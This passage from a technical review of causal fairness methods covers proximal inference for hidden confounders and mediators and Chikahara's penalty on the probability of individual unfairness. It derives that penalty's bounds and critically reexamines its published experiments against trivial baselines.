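where $H$ and the error terms are independent and normal, with variance 1. A regression of ratings on strength alone gives a slope of 1. Adding both proxies to the regression reduces the slope to 0.5, which is still wrong because the proxies measure experience with error.

Rissanen and Marttinen, building on a 2014 result by Kuroki and Pearl, derive a formula for the true effect:

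$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(M,Y)\operatorname{Cov}(P_1,P_2) - \operatorname{Cov}(P_2,Y)\operatorname{Cov}(P_1,M)}{\operatorname{Var}(M)\operatorname{Cov}(P_1,P_2) - \operatorname{Cov}(P_1,M)\operatorname{Cov}(P_2,M)} = \frac{2\times 1 - 2\times 1}{2\times 1 - 1\times 1} = 0 .$$

It works because experience is the only reason the two proxies agree, so their covariance shows how well they measure it. The formula requires linear relationships and proxies related to the confounder. The proxies must also be independent of each other given $H$, and linked to strength and the rating only through $H$. Swapping $P_1$ and $P_2$ should give the same answer, which provides a partial check. But if the manager reads both the reference and the test result and weights them equally, the estimate would pass this check and still be wrong.

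Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference*, extend the idea to a hidden mediator. They ask whether a patient's race, sex or income ($A$) affects a diagnosis ($Y$) other than through the patient's true state of health ($M$), which nobody observes directly. They use laboratory results ($X$) and questionnaire answers ($Z$) as proxies for health, and adjust for other recorded characteristics ($W$).

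The method looks for a bridge function $q$, which replaces health with the laboratory results but gives the same average diagnosis at every state of health:

$$E[Y \mid A, M, W] = E[q(A,X,W) \mid A, M, W] .$$

Suppose that each unit of $M$ raises the chance of a diagnosis by 0.1 and a laboratory result by 0.5. Then $q$ gives the laboratory result a weight of 0.2, because $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. An ordinary regression would give it a smaller weight because the result contains measurement error, and would attribute part of the effect of health to the patient's race or sex. To find the right weight without observing $M$, the analyst uses the questionnaires and solves

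$$E[Y - q(A,X,W) \mid A, Z, W] = 0 .$$

The direct effect is then the average of $q(1,X,W) - q(0,X,W)$. This is a controlled direct effect, which compares both values of the attribute at the same state of health, so it does not require cross-world independence.

The version that Liu and colleagues apply to data requires several conditions:

- The questionnaire answers do not influence the diagnosis, and the attribute does not directly influence the laboratory results.
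- The diagnosis depends linearly on the attribute, health and the laboratory results, which in turn depend linearly on health.
- There are at least as many laboratory measures as dimensions of health, and together they distinguish all of these dimensions.
- Some combination of the attribute and the questionnaire answers is uncorrelated with the laboratory results but still correlated with the attribute. This fails if the attribute almost completely determines health.

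Liu and colleagues provide tests for violations of these conditions. They applied the method to 102 pairs of attributes and diagnoses in the UK Biobank, which has data on more than 500,000 people, and report that it detected several biases that earlier research had identified. Although they recommend choosing the proxies and estimating the effects on separate data, they used the same data for both, so their results demonstrate the method but are not reliable estimates. Their questionnaires covered pain, sleep and mental health. If some patients understate their pain both on a questionnaire and to a doctor, their answers and diagnoses will be related even after accounting for their true health.

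Sometimes the outcome itself is hidden, as when police records contain arrests but not all crimes. *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (2026) shows that even biased proxies can identify effects on such an outcome. The method needs three sets of proxies and six assumptions beyond the usual ones about causal effects.

Proximal methods identify only average effects, so opposite biases can still cancel out. Liu and colleagues' linear model assumes the same average direct effect at every state of health, so its estimate of bias could be zero even if doctors diagnosed mildly ill women too often and severely ill women too rarely.

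## The penalty on the probability of individual unfairness when ignorability holds

A classifier that uses only inputs the sensitive attribute cannot change is fair to each person, but it gives up whatever the other inputs could add. Chikahara and colleagues keep all the inputs, including gender and number of children, and add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty serves to reduce the probability of individual unfairness (PIU),

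$$\text{PIU} = P(Y_0 \neq Y_\pi),$$

which is the share of people whose decision would change if their attribute changed along the unfair pathways only. The original version of the method assumes ignorability and the absence of a recanting witness.

A PIU of zero is the strictest criterion in the first section, so it also makes the mean unfair effect zero in every group of people with identical records. *Accurate and Fair Machine Learning based on Causality* (Chikahara, 2022) explains that the method doesn't target these group means directly because they condition on mediators, which makes them hard to estimate. Earlier methods get around this by assuming additive noise, but the hiring example violates that assumption because its equation for number of children multiplies the noise by qualifications. The PIU can't be estimated from data either, but the data do limit its possible values.

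A small PIU guarantees much less than a PIU of zero, because it is an average over groups:

$$\text{PIU} = \sum_x P(X=x)\,P(Y_0 \neq Y_\pi \mid X=x).$$

A PIU of 0.05 could mean that everyone faces a 5% chance of an unfair decision, or that the classifier treats every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population unfairly.

### Bounding the PIU from two hiring rates

Let $\alpha = P(Y_0=1)$ and $\beta = P(Y_\pi=1)$. In the hiring example, $\alpha$ is the share of applicants the classifier would hire if all were women, and $\beta$ is the share it would hire after a switch to male along the unfair pathways. Ignorability identifies both rates. Chikahara and colleagues prove that, whatever the joint distribution of the two outcomes,

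$$\text{PIU} \le 2\,[\alpha(1-\beta)+\beta(1-\alpha)].$$

The bracketed expression is what the PIU would be if the two outcomes were independent, so the true PIU is at most twice that value.

To prove this, let $p_{10}$ be the probability that the classifier hires someone under $Y_0$ only, $p_{01}$ the probability that it hires them under $Y_\pi$ only, and $p_{11}$ the probability that it hires them under both. The PIU is $p_{10}+p_{01}$. People hired under $Y_0$ only are among those hired under $Y_0$ and among those rejected under $Y_\pi$, so $p_{10} \le \min\{\alpha, 1-\beta\}$. In the same way, $p_{01} \le \min\{\beta, 1-\alpha\}$. Adding these gives

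$$\text{PIU} \le \min\{\beta,1-\alpha\}+\min\{\alpha,1-\beta\}.$$

Suppose first that $\alpha+\beta \le 1$. The right-hand side is then $\alpha+\beta$, and the theorem follows if $\alpha+\beta-4\alpha\beta \ge 0$. A number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so

$$\alpha+\beta-4\alpha\beta \;\ge\; (\alpha+\beta)^2-4\alpha\beta \;=\; (\alpha-\beta)^2 \;\ge\; 0 .$$

If $\alpha+\beta$ exceeds 1, exchanging the labels "hire" and "reject" replaces $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with $1-\alpha$ and $1-\beta$, whose sum is below 1. The exchange leaves both bounds unchanged, and the same argument then applies.

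There is also a lower bound. Since $p_{10}=\alpha-p_{11}$ and $p_{01}=\beta-p_{11}$, the PIU equals $\alpha+\beta-2p_{11}$. The overlap $p_{11}$ cannot exceed the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the PIU is at least $|\alpha-\beta|$. Together,

$$|\alpha-\beta| \;\le\; \text{PIU} \;\le\; \min\{\beta,1-\alpha\}+\min\{\alpha,1-\beta\}.$$

These are the tightest limits that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allow, because some joint distribution attains each of them.

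| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Smallest possible PIU | Largest possible PIU | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Chikahara points out that an earlier general result by Rubinstein and Singla would give a factor of 200 instead of 2. The factor can't be lower than 2, because at $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ the two outcomes could always be opposite, which makes the PIU 1 and the expression in brackets 0.5. The tighter upper limit requires only the same two rates, so it is the better one to report as a guarantee. The product is more convenient for training because it is smooth, whereas the tighter limit has a kink at $\alpha+\beta=1$.

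### Training the classifier

The classifier's parameters $\theta$ minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L_\theta(x_i,y_i) + \lambda\, G_\theta, \qquad G_\theta = \hat\beta(1-\hat\alpha)+\hat\alpha(1-\hat\beta).$$

Here $L_\theta$ measures the prediction error for one person, and $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ are the weighted estimates $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_\pi$ from the first section. The analyst chooses $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the penalty. Training proceeds as follows:

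1. Draw the causal graph, choose the unfair pathways, and check that the graph has no recanting witness.
2. Fit models that predict gender from qualifications alone, from qualifications and number of children, and from the full record.
3. Use these models to compute a weight for each person. The weights do not depend on $\theta$, so this happens once.
4. Take a batch of people, run the classifier on their records, and compute the average loss, $\hat\alpha$, $\hat\beta$ and the penalty.
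5. Change $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeat with the next batch.
6. Train again with other values of $\lambda$ and choose among the resulting classifiers.

The criterion in step 6 needs to include fairness, because accuracy alone would usually favour $\lambda=0$. Chikahara tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25 and trained for 1,000 passes through the data for each value.

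Step 4 can produce a negative penalty in small batches, because the weights in a batch need not average exactly 1. For example, a classifier that hires everyone could have $\hat\alpha=\hat\beta=1.05$. The penalty would then be −0.105, which would reward the classifier only because the weights average more than 1. Dividing each estimate by its average weight prevents this.

After training, the penalty's value on a large sample gives a guarantee. For a given sum $\alpha+\beta$, the product $\alpha\beta$ is largest when the two rates are equal. It follows that if $G_\theta$ is at most $\delta$, with $\delta \le 0.5$, then

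$$\text{PIU} \le 1-\sqrt{1-2\delta},$$

apart from error in the estimated rates. A penalty of 0.1 therefore limits the PIU to about 0.106, although the theorem by itself gives 0.2. A penalty of 0.5 or more guarantees nothing.

### Limiting the average effect instead

Nabi and Shpitser's method limits $|\alpha-\beta|$, the size of the average unfair effect. This is also the lower bound on the PIU, the smallest value consistent with the two rates. Chikahara and colleagues instead control the largest such value.

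The difference matters most at $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, as with the four applicants in the first section. Such a classifier satisfies Nabi and Shpitser's constraint however strict the analyst makes it, although the PIU could be anything from 0 to 1. Capping the penalty at 0.1 would rule out this classifier. Among classifiers with equal rates, the cap would allow only those that hire at most about 5% or at least about 95% under both settings.

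The stricter rule, which limits the largest possible PIU, also rejects many fair classifiers. Suppose a classifier looks only at qualifications, which gender does not affect in the hiring graph, and hires the best-qualified 30% of applicants. Nobody's decision depends on gender, so the PIU is zero. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3, so the penalty is 0.42, the same as for a classifier with those rates that treats 60% of people unfairly. The rule rejects fair classifiers for the same reason that limiting the average effect lets unfair ones through, which is that the joint distribution is unknown.

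### Accuracy and measured unfairness

Chikahara and colleagues compared the penalty with four alternatives. Two were neural networks, one with no fairness constraint and one with Nabi and Shpitser's limit on the average effect. The other two were Chiappa's PSCF, which recomputes features along the unfair pathways, and a method that deletes every input on an unfair pathway.

They used three datasets:

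- The first synthetic dataset follows the hiring graph, with 5,000 applicants for training and 1,000 for testing. Its equations multiply noise terms by qualifications, which violates PSCF's assumptions.
- The German credit data cover 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 100 were for testing. The unfair pathways are the direct one from gender and the one through savings, account balance and housing.
- The Adult data have 34,001 people for training and 10,870 for testing, and the task is to predict an income above $50,000. The unfair pathways are the direct one and all those that pass through marital status.

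Chikahara later repeated the experiments with 20 random splits of each dataset. Each cell below shows the neural networks' average accuracy in per cent, followed by the ranking measure used earlier, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row is an addition to the original comparison, based on the share of the larger class in each dataset.

| Method | First synthetic | German credit | Adult |
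|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88.0; 0.874 | 77.1; 0.722 | 83.2; 0.801 |
| Limit on average effect | 84.5; 0.845 | 71.9; 0.673 | 80.3; 0.702 |
| PSCF | 75.3; 0.720 | 75.1; 0.592 | 74.2; 0.642 |
| PIU penalty | 80.1; 0.786 | 74.0; 0.638 | 75.4; 0.618 |
| Inputs deleted | 76.6; 0.760 | 71.1; 0.595 | 74.8; 0.604 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 53; 0.5 | 70; 0.5 | 75; 0.5 |

With the penalty, all the measures of unfairness that Chikahara could calculate were close to zero. With the limit on the average effect, that effect was close to zero, but the upper bound on the PIU remained large. As Chikahara notes, a large upper bound doesn't prove that those predictions were unfair to anyone. Nobody can calculate the true PIU for the real datasets.

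On the first synthetic dataset, the true PIU under the penalty was 0.060. That is low, but about six applicants in a hundred would still get a different decision if their gender changed along the unfair pathways. Deleting the inputs brings this to zero but lowers accuracy by 3.5 percentage points.

Chikahara also trained an "oracle", a classifier whose penalty uses the true PIU, with the same value of $\lambda$:

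| Penalty | Accuracy | Ranking measure | True PIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 80.1% | 0.786 | 0.060 |
| True PIU | 79.2% | 0.774 | 0.032 |

Chikahara takes the small differences as a sign that the bound is tight. They show only that, on this dataset, training with the bound works nearly as well as training with the true value. A bound can work well for training even when it is far from the true value. To compare the two penalties properly, Chikahara would have had to tune $\lambda$ separately for each. The oracle also cut the PIU by almost half while losing 0.9 points of accuracy, a larger reduction per point lost than deleting inputs gives. Plečko and Bareinboim propose comparing constraints by such a ratio, the reduction in discrimination relative to the extra prediction loss.

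A second synthetic dataset has purely additive noise, as PSCF assumes. On it, the penalty and PSCF performed almost the same, with accuracies of 72.3% and 72.5%, compared with 79.4% without a constraint. On the first dataset, where the equations don't have the form PSCF assumes, the penalty was 4.8 points more accurate than PSCF. This supports the main argument for the penalty, that it doesn't depend on the form of the equations.

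### The pull towards one decision for everyone

About 75% of the people in the Adult sample have the lower income, so a program that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time, as the last row of the large table shows. The penalised network reached 75.4% accuracy, and the network in the original 2021 paper reached 75.2%. PSCF and the network with deleted inputs both did slightly worse than this trivial program.

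In the 2021 paper, penalised logistic regression, a simpler classifier, had an error rate of 24.8% on Adult, with a 95% interval from 24.1% to 25.5%. Predicting a low income for everyone has an error rate within that interval. Chikahara and colleagues report a significant advantage over deleting the inputs, for which they list an error rate of 26.6%. But the accuracy in their table corresponds to an error rate of 25.6%, and with that figure the two methods' intervals would overlap.

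Accuracy falls towards this level because the classifier approaches the same decision for everyone in the sample as the penalty $G_\theta$ approaches zero. The penalty is zero only when the rates $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ are both 0 or both 1. Each rate is a positively weighted average of the classifier's outputs, one over the women and the other over the men. Since the outputs are non-negative, such an average can be zero only if every output is zero.

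The tighter upper bound is also zero only at these two points, and no valid bound that uses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ alone can be lower. The two rates guarantee a PIU of at most 0.05 only if $\alpha+\beta$ is at most 0.05 or at least 1.95.

Chikahara and colleagues concede that their condition may be too strict. A classifier with zero PIU can still give different people different decisions, as long as each person's own two outcomes agree. Replacing the PIU with its bound rules out such classifiers.

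### How much room a finite penalty leaves

Chikahara's reply to the worry about constant predictions is that in practice $\lambda$ is finite. The penalty then acts mainly on people with large weights, so the classifier can still vary its predictions for the rest. The derivative of the penalty with respect to one person's predicted probability $c_i$ makes this exact:

$$\frac{\partial G_\theta}{\partial c_i} = \frac{\hat w_i}{n}\,(1-2\hat\beta)\ \text{ for a woman}, \qquad \frac{\partial G_\theta}{\partial c_i} = \frac{\hat w_i}{n}\,(1-2\hat\alpha)\ \text{ for a man}.$$

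The penalty's pressure is proportional to its weight. The results also suggest that the classifiers did not give everyone the same prediction. On the Adult data, the penalised network still ranked people better than chance. On the COMPAS data on reoffending, where the larger class is 53%, the network penalised using the graph that Chikahara treats as correct was 63.1% accurate, compared with 67.6% for an unconstrained network.

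The first synthetic dataset looks like the best evidence, but a fault in the data weakens it. About 47% of its applicants have a positive outcome, so a classifier with 80.1% accuracy must give a positive prediction to at least 27% of all applicants. Part of the classifier's freedom to make these predictions comes from how the data define strength, as $3A + 0.4\,Q\,U_M$ with $U_M$ between 0.1 and 3. At $Q=2$, women's strength lies between 0.08 and 2.4 and men's between 3.08 and 5.4, so every man is stronger than every woman. The ranges don't overlap for any $Q$ between −2 and 2, which covers more than a third of the applicants.

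This violates positivity, one of the conditions for estimating $\beta$. With accurate models of gender, the men concerned get a weight of zero, so they have no effect on the penalty. Even if the classifier hired everyone, $\hat\beta$ would stay well below 1. The PIU of 0.060 is unaffected, because Chikahara calculated it from simulated pairs of outcomes, but the experiment is weak evidence of how much individual unfairness the penalty allows when its assumptions hold.

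The penalty also constrains some people's predictions more than others. A woman's weight is $1/\hat P(A{=}0 \mid q_i)$, which is never below 1, so the penalty constrains every woman's prediction. If half the applicants are women and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.05, the classifier can hire at most 10% of them. A man's weight can be close to zero if his strength is rare among women, so the people whose predictions remain free are mostly such men.

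The signs of the two derivatives cause a more serious problem. When both rates are below one half, lowering any woman's predicted probability reduces the penalty, even if the classifier already hires women at a lower rate than men.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have equal qualifications, half are women, and number of children plays no role. Of the men, 400 are strong, compared with 100 of the women. Managers hired exactly the strong applicants, and strength is a legitimate ground. A strong woman has a weight of 2 and a strong man a weight of 0.5, which gives:

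| Rule | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Penalty | True PIU | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire all strong applicants | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0 | 0% |
| Hire strong men only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Hire nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The first rule makes no errors and is fair to everyone. The second rejects every strong woman because of her gender, yet its penalty is lower. If training minimised the error rate plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, it would select the first rule for $\lambda$ below about 0.83, the second for $\lambda$ between 0.83 and 2, and a constant rule that hires nobody or everybody for $\lambda$ above 2. In this example, a moderate $\lambda$ introduces direct discrimination even though ignorability holds and the estimates are exact. The second rule's average effect is 0.2, so adding a limit on the average effect below that value would exclude it.

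The reply therefore shows that a penalised classifier need not be constant, but it does not restore the guarantee. A value of $\lambda$ that allows predictions to vary usually does so by leaving the bound well above zero. When the bound is close to zero, nearly all the remaining variation is among people with very small weights.

One change would give the classifier more legitimate room. Ignorability identifies the two rates at each level of qualifications, so the analyst can compute the upper limit separately at each level and average the results:

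$$\text{PIU} \le \sum_q P(q)\,\big[\min\{\beta_q,1-\alpha_q\}+\min\{\alpha_q,1-\beta_q\}\big].$$

A classifier that hires everyone in the better-qualified half and nobody in the other half has overall rates that are both 0.5, so the original bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. But at each level of qualifications, both rates are 0 or both are 1, so the new bound is zero. A penalty based on this bound would no longer push a classifier that decides on qualifications towards giving everyone the same decision. It would still discourage varied decisions among equally qualified people, including those based on strength. It also needs enough data to estimate two rates at every level of qualifications.

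## Changing the penalty to allow for latent confounders

The penalty on the probability of individual unfairness (PIU) depends on two rates, $\alpha = P(Y_0=1)$ and $\beta = P(Y_\pi=1)$. A latent confounder can make either of them impossible to estimate. Chikahara and colleagues therefore extend the penalty to cases where the analyst knows only a range for each rate, from $l_\alpha$ to $u_\alpha$ and from $l_\beta$ to $u_\beta$. The extended penalty is

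$$G = u_\beta(1-l_\alpha) + (1-l_\beta)\,u_\alpha .$$

The proof takes one step from the original theorem, which limits the PIU to $2[\beta(1-\alpha)+(1-\beta)\alpha]$. None of the four factors in the brackets can be negative, and none can exceed its replacement in $G$: $\beta$ is at most $u_\beta$, $1-\alpha$ is at most $1-l_\alpha$, and so on. Hence

$$\text{PIU} \le 2G .$$

If both ranges shrink to single values, $G$ becomes the original penalty. The guarantee has four conditions:

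- The decision is yes or no, as in the original theorem.
- The ranges contain the true rates of the classifier in question. Both rates change whenever training changes the classifier, so the analyst has to recompute the ranges throughout training and again at the end.
- Someone has derived bounds for the causal graph and for the pathways that the analyst considers unfair. Chikahara and colleagues use the bounds of Miles and colleagues, which need a mediator with separate values and an attribute that is as good as random given the covariates.
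- The data are plentiful enough to estimate those bounds, including how common each value of the mediator is in the baseline group.

The extended penalty is looser than necessary because it sets $\beta$ to its highest value in one term and its lowest in the other. A tighter limit uses the sum of the two rates. For known rates, the largest possible PIU is $\alpha+\beta$ if the sum is at most 1, and $2-\alpha-\beta$ otherwise. With ranges, the limit is therefore $u_\alpha+u_\beta$ if that is below 1, and $2-l_\alpha-l_\beta$ if $l_\alpha+l_\beta$ is above 1. In every other case the sum could be exactly 1, so the limit is 1.

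### The hiring example with a hidden health condition

Suppose again that an unrecorded health condition affects both strength and number of children. It breaks the cross-world independence needed to estimate $\beta$, but $\alpha$ is still the rate at which the classifier hires women. With 40% of the women strong, and average predictions for men of 0.3 (weak) and 0.6 (strong), the bounds put $\beta$ between 0 and 0.7. If the classifier hires weak women with probability 0.2 and strong women with probability 0.5, then $\alpha = 0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.5 = 0.32$. The penalty is

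$$G = 0.7\times 0.68 + 1\times 0.32 = 0.796 .$$

Twice this is about 1.59, which doesn't constrain a probability because it is above 1. The better limit, $\alpha+\beta$, doesn't help either, because it could be anything from 0.32 to 1.02. If an analyst could assume cross-world independence, $\beta$ would be 0.42 and the limit would be 0.74, which is still high.

A classifier can have a low limit because it hires almost nobody. If every average prediction is 0.02, for both men and women, $\beta$ is at most $0.02+0.02=0.04$, and the extended penalty guarantees a PIU of at most about 0.12. The table compares this with other cases.

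| Levels of strength | Average predictions for men | $\alpha$ | Range of $\beta$ | Twice the penalty | Better limit on the PIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.32 | 0 to 0.70 | 1.59 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 at both | 0.02 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 10, equally common | 0.02 at all | 0.02 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The original penalty already favours giving everyone the same decision. Wide ranges increase this tendency, and so does having more mediator values. With ten levels of strength, the average prediction would have to fall to 0.004 to bring the upper limit on $\beta$ back to 0.04.

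The classifier in the last row hires every strong applicant and no weak ones, regardless of gender or children. Miles and colleagues note that their bounds coincide when the potential outcome at each mediator value takes only one value, as it does here, so the hidden condition causes no uncertainty about $\beta$. The classifier is also fair to everyone, because it uses no input on an unfair pathway. But the best limit on its PIU is 0.80, because the joint distribution is still unknown.

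### Kinks and flat stretches

The bounds contain minimums and maximums, so the penalty has no derivative at some points. Chikahara and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to guarantee that training converges, and they leave finding smoother bounds to future work.

The bounds are flat over long stretches, which is a worse problem than their kinks, since gradient methods often cope with kinks in practice. Let $p_m$ be the share of women at strength $m$, and $g_m$ the average prediction for men at that strength. The upper limit on $\beta$ is a sum of terms $\min\{p_m,g_m\}$, each of which stays at $p_m$ once $g_m$ exceeds $p_m$, regardless of further changes in the classifier's predictions. The lower limit is a sum of terms $\max\{0,p_m+g_m-1\}$, each of which stays at zero until $g_m$ exceeds $1-p_m$.

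With ten equally common levels of strength, both limits are flat whenever all the average predictions lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The range for $\beta$ is then 0 to 1, and the penalty is

$$G = 1\times(1-\alpha) + 1\times\alpha = 1$$

for any $\alpha$. Its gradient is zero, so a larger penalty weight $\lambda$ makes no difference. Only the prediction loss can move the classifier out of this region.

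One remedy is to replace $\min\{p_m,g_m\}$ with $\sqrt{p_m g_m}$ during training. The square root is never smaller than the minimum, so the upper bound remains valid, and it changes with $g_m$ everywhere above zero. Similarly, $1-\sum_m\sqrt{p_m(1-g_m)}$ is a valid lower bound. Both are looser than the original bounds, so the analyst should calculate the final guarantee from the originals.

The kinks also bias estimation. Suppose $p_m$ and $g_m$ are both 0.4, and the analyst knows $g_m$ but estimates $p_m$ from 100 women, with a standard error of about 0.05. An estimate below 0.4 lowers the minimum, but an estimate above 0.4 leaves it unchanged, so the estimated minimum is about 0.38 on average. Such errors make the range too narrow and the guarantee too optimistic.

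*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate such bounds for the share of people a treatment harms along a direct or an indirect pathway. In the notation used here, this share is $P(Y_\pi < Y_0)$. The PIU also counts the people who gain. Adding the upper limits on the share harmed and the share who gain gives the same limit on the PIU as before.

The method computes the limits within groups of people with the same covariates and averages them across groups. It fits its models on one part of the data, evaluates them on another, and adds a correction for errors in the models. In 300 runs of one simulated setting with 5,000 people, the corrected intervals contained the true limits on total harm every time, while the uncorrected intervals contained them in only 7% of runs.

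The method assumes ignorability for both the treatment and the mediator, so it does not solve the problem of latent confounders. Yan and colleagues apply it to a US experiment that offered families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. They estimate that the vouchers worsened the mental health of at least 27% of the adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty. The experiment assigned the vouchers at random, but not the poverty of the neighbourhoods where people then lived. An unrecorded cause of both poverty and mental health could therefore make the 27% estimate wrong.

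### A mismatch in the published example

Chikahara and colleagues illustrate the extension with a graph in which the attribute $A$ affects two recorded variables, $R$ and $M$, and the decision. $R$ also affects $M$, and both affect the decision. A latent confounder $H$ affects $R$ and the decision. The only unfair pathway is the direct one, $A\to Y$, so the definition of a path-specific effect gives

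$$Y_\pi = h\big(1,\,R(0),\,M(0)\big).$$

The published upper limit on $\beta$ is

$$\sum_m \min\Big\{P(M{=}m\mid A{=}0),\ \sum_r c_\theta(1,m,r)\,P(R{=}r\mid A{=}1)\Big\}.$$

The last factor, the distribution of $R$ among people with $A=1$, stands for $R(1)$. The formula therefore appears to bound the rate for $h(1,R(1),M(0))$, where the attribute changes along both $A\to Y$ and $A\to R\to Y$. Miles and colleagues define the quantity they bound in the same way. With those two pathways, $R$ is a recanting witness, so the data would not identify the effect even if $H$ did not exist.

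For the direct pathway alone, no bounds are necessary. $R(0)$ and $M(0)$ belong to the same setting of the attribute, so the records of people with $A=0$ show them together. The attribute shares no hidden cause with anything in this graph, and the classifier never sees $H$. Therefore

$$\alpha = \sum_{r,m} P(r,m\mid A{=}0)\,c_\theta(0,m,r), \qquad \beta = \sum_{r,m} P(r,m\mid A{=}0)\,c_\theta(1,m,r).$$

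If the classifier is deterministic, the analyst can do even better and calculate the PIU itself. It is the share of people with $A=0$ whose prediction changes when the analyst switches their recorded attribute to 1 and runs the classifier again. A training penalty could use this directly, for example by averaging the absolute difference between the two predicted probabilities.

Using ranges where exact values are available can give a fair classifier a large penalty. Take a classifier that ignores $A$, which makes it perfectly fair along the direct pathway. Suppose $M$ has two values, and 40% of people with $A=0$ have the higher one. Suppose also that the average prediction is 0.3 for the lower value and 0.6 for the higher, under either distribution of $R$. The published formulas then give a range of 0 to 0.7 for both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The penalty is $0.7+0.7=1.4$, out of a possible 2,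 even though the classifier's PIU is zero.

The theorem is unaffected. The extended penalty is appropriate when both the direct pathway and the pathway through $R$ are unfair, or in the hiring example with the hidden health condition.

### The experiment with a latent confounder

Chikahara and colleagues tested the extended penalty on data simulated from this graph, with 5,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing in each of 10 runs. The last row of the table was added for this report and is calculated below.

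| Method | Accuracy | Measured unfairness along $A\to Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 97.2% | Not zero |
| Limit on average effect | 96.3% | Further from zero than with the extended penalty |
| Original penalty | 96.1% | Further from zero than with the extended penalty |
| Extended penalty | 95.7% | Close to zero |
| Inputs removed | 94.0% | Exactly zero |
| Chiappa's PSCF | 93.8% | Exactly zero |
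| Positive prediction for everyone | about 95.5% | Exactly zero |

Chikahara and colleagues conclude that the extended penalty strikes a better balance between accuracy and fairness than PSCF or removing inputs. To judge this, one needs to know how common positive outcomes are. The published equations are

$$R = 3A + \lfloor 10H\rfloor + \lfloor U_R\rfloor, \qquad M = A + R + \lfloor U_M\rfloor,$$

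where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. $H$, $U_R$ and $U_M$ are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and 60% of people have $A=1$. The log-odds of a positive outcome are $-10+5A+R+M+10H$.

For people with $A=0$, the log-odds have a mean of about 20.5 and a standard deviation of about 15, so roughly 91% of their outcomes are positive. For people with $A=1$, the mean is about 32.5, and roughly 98% of outcomes are positive. Overall, between 95% and 96% of outcomes are positive.

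A program that predicted a positive outcome for everyone would therefore be about as accurate as the classifier with the extended penalty, and more accurate than the two methods that classifier is said to improve on. It would also be perfectly fair, so the experiment is no evidence that the extended penalty balances accuracy and fairness well.

The equations also allow a much more accurate fair classifier. By the same kind of calculation, predicting a positive outcome whenever $R$ is at least 3 would be right nearly 99% of the time. This rule ignores $A$, so $A$ has no direct effect on anyone's prediction. A network with only $A$ removed could learn the rule from $R$, so the reported 94.0% does not show how much accuracy must be lost by removing $A$. Either the reported network fitted the data poorly, or the data came from equations other than the published ones.

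Chikahara and colleagues attribute the fairer predictions to more reliable estimates of the two rates. But ordinary estimates are valid in this graph for predictions along the direct pathway. More likely, the extended penalty pushed the classifier harder towards making the same prediction for everyone. $M$ takes dozens of values here, and each occurs in at most about 8% of people with $A=0$. Even a classifier that gave everyone a 98% chance of a positive prediction would have an extended penalty of about 0.87, which is too high to guarantee anything.

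In the doctoral thesis, Chikahara repeated the test with a different equation for the outcome. The classifier was 85.1% accurate with the extended penalty, 86.0% with the original penalty, 89.1% without a constraint and 83.8% with inputs removed. With the extended penalty, it scored 0.822 on the ranking measure, so it clearly distinguished between people.

Whether 85.1% accuracy is good depends on the share of positive outcomes, which the thesis reports inconsistently. Its table of datasets lists 76%, which would put the extended penalty nine points above always predicting a positive outcome. But its equations imply about 89%, which would put it four points below. The equations also imply that a simple cutoff on $R$ would be about 97% accurate, far above the unconstrained network. The 76% is therefore more plausible, and the printed equations probably contain an error.

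An analyst with real data would have only the upper limit on the PIU, and neither version of the experiment reports it. The experiments therefore do not show whether the limit was low enough to be useful. In a 2022 talk, Chikahara still described unobserved confounders as an open problem.

### Several candidate graphs

The thesis adds another extension, for analysts who are unsure which causal graph is correct. Chikahara computes the original penalty separately for each of $k$ candidate graphs, with the pathways that are unfair in that graph, and averages the results:

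$$G = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} G^{(j)} .$$

The idea comes from Multi-World Fairness, an earlier method that adds up unfairness over several complete causal models. Chikahara's version needs only the graphs, not the structural equations.

Averaging weakens the guarantee. If the correct graph is among five candidates and the average penalty is 0.1, the penalty for the correct graph could be as high as 0.5, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee that it is at most 0.1, the analyst would have to reduce the average to 0.02. If the analyst penalised the largest of the five values instead, reducing that value to 0.1 would guarantee the same limit for every candidate.

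Chikahara first tested the averaged penalty on simulated data with one correct and one incorrect graph. Accuracy was 70.5% with both graphs, 71.4% with only the correct one and 71.2% with only the incorrect one. Using both graphs produced fairer predictions than using only the incorrect one. But all three versions were far less accurate than the unconstrained network (86.3%) and only slightly more accurate than removing inputs (68.3%).

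On the COMPAS data on reoffending, five candidate graphs together gave 63.4% accuracy. The four graphs that Chikahara considers incorrect gave between 61.2% and 62.5% when used alone. They are incorrect because they leave out the influence of a defendant's attributes on the COMPAS risk score, which the software calculates from those attributes.

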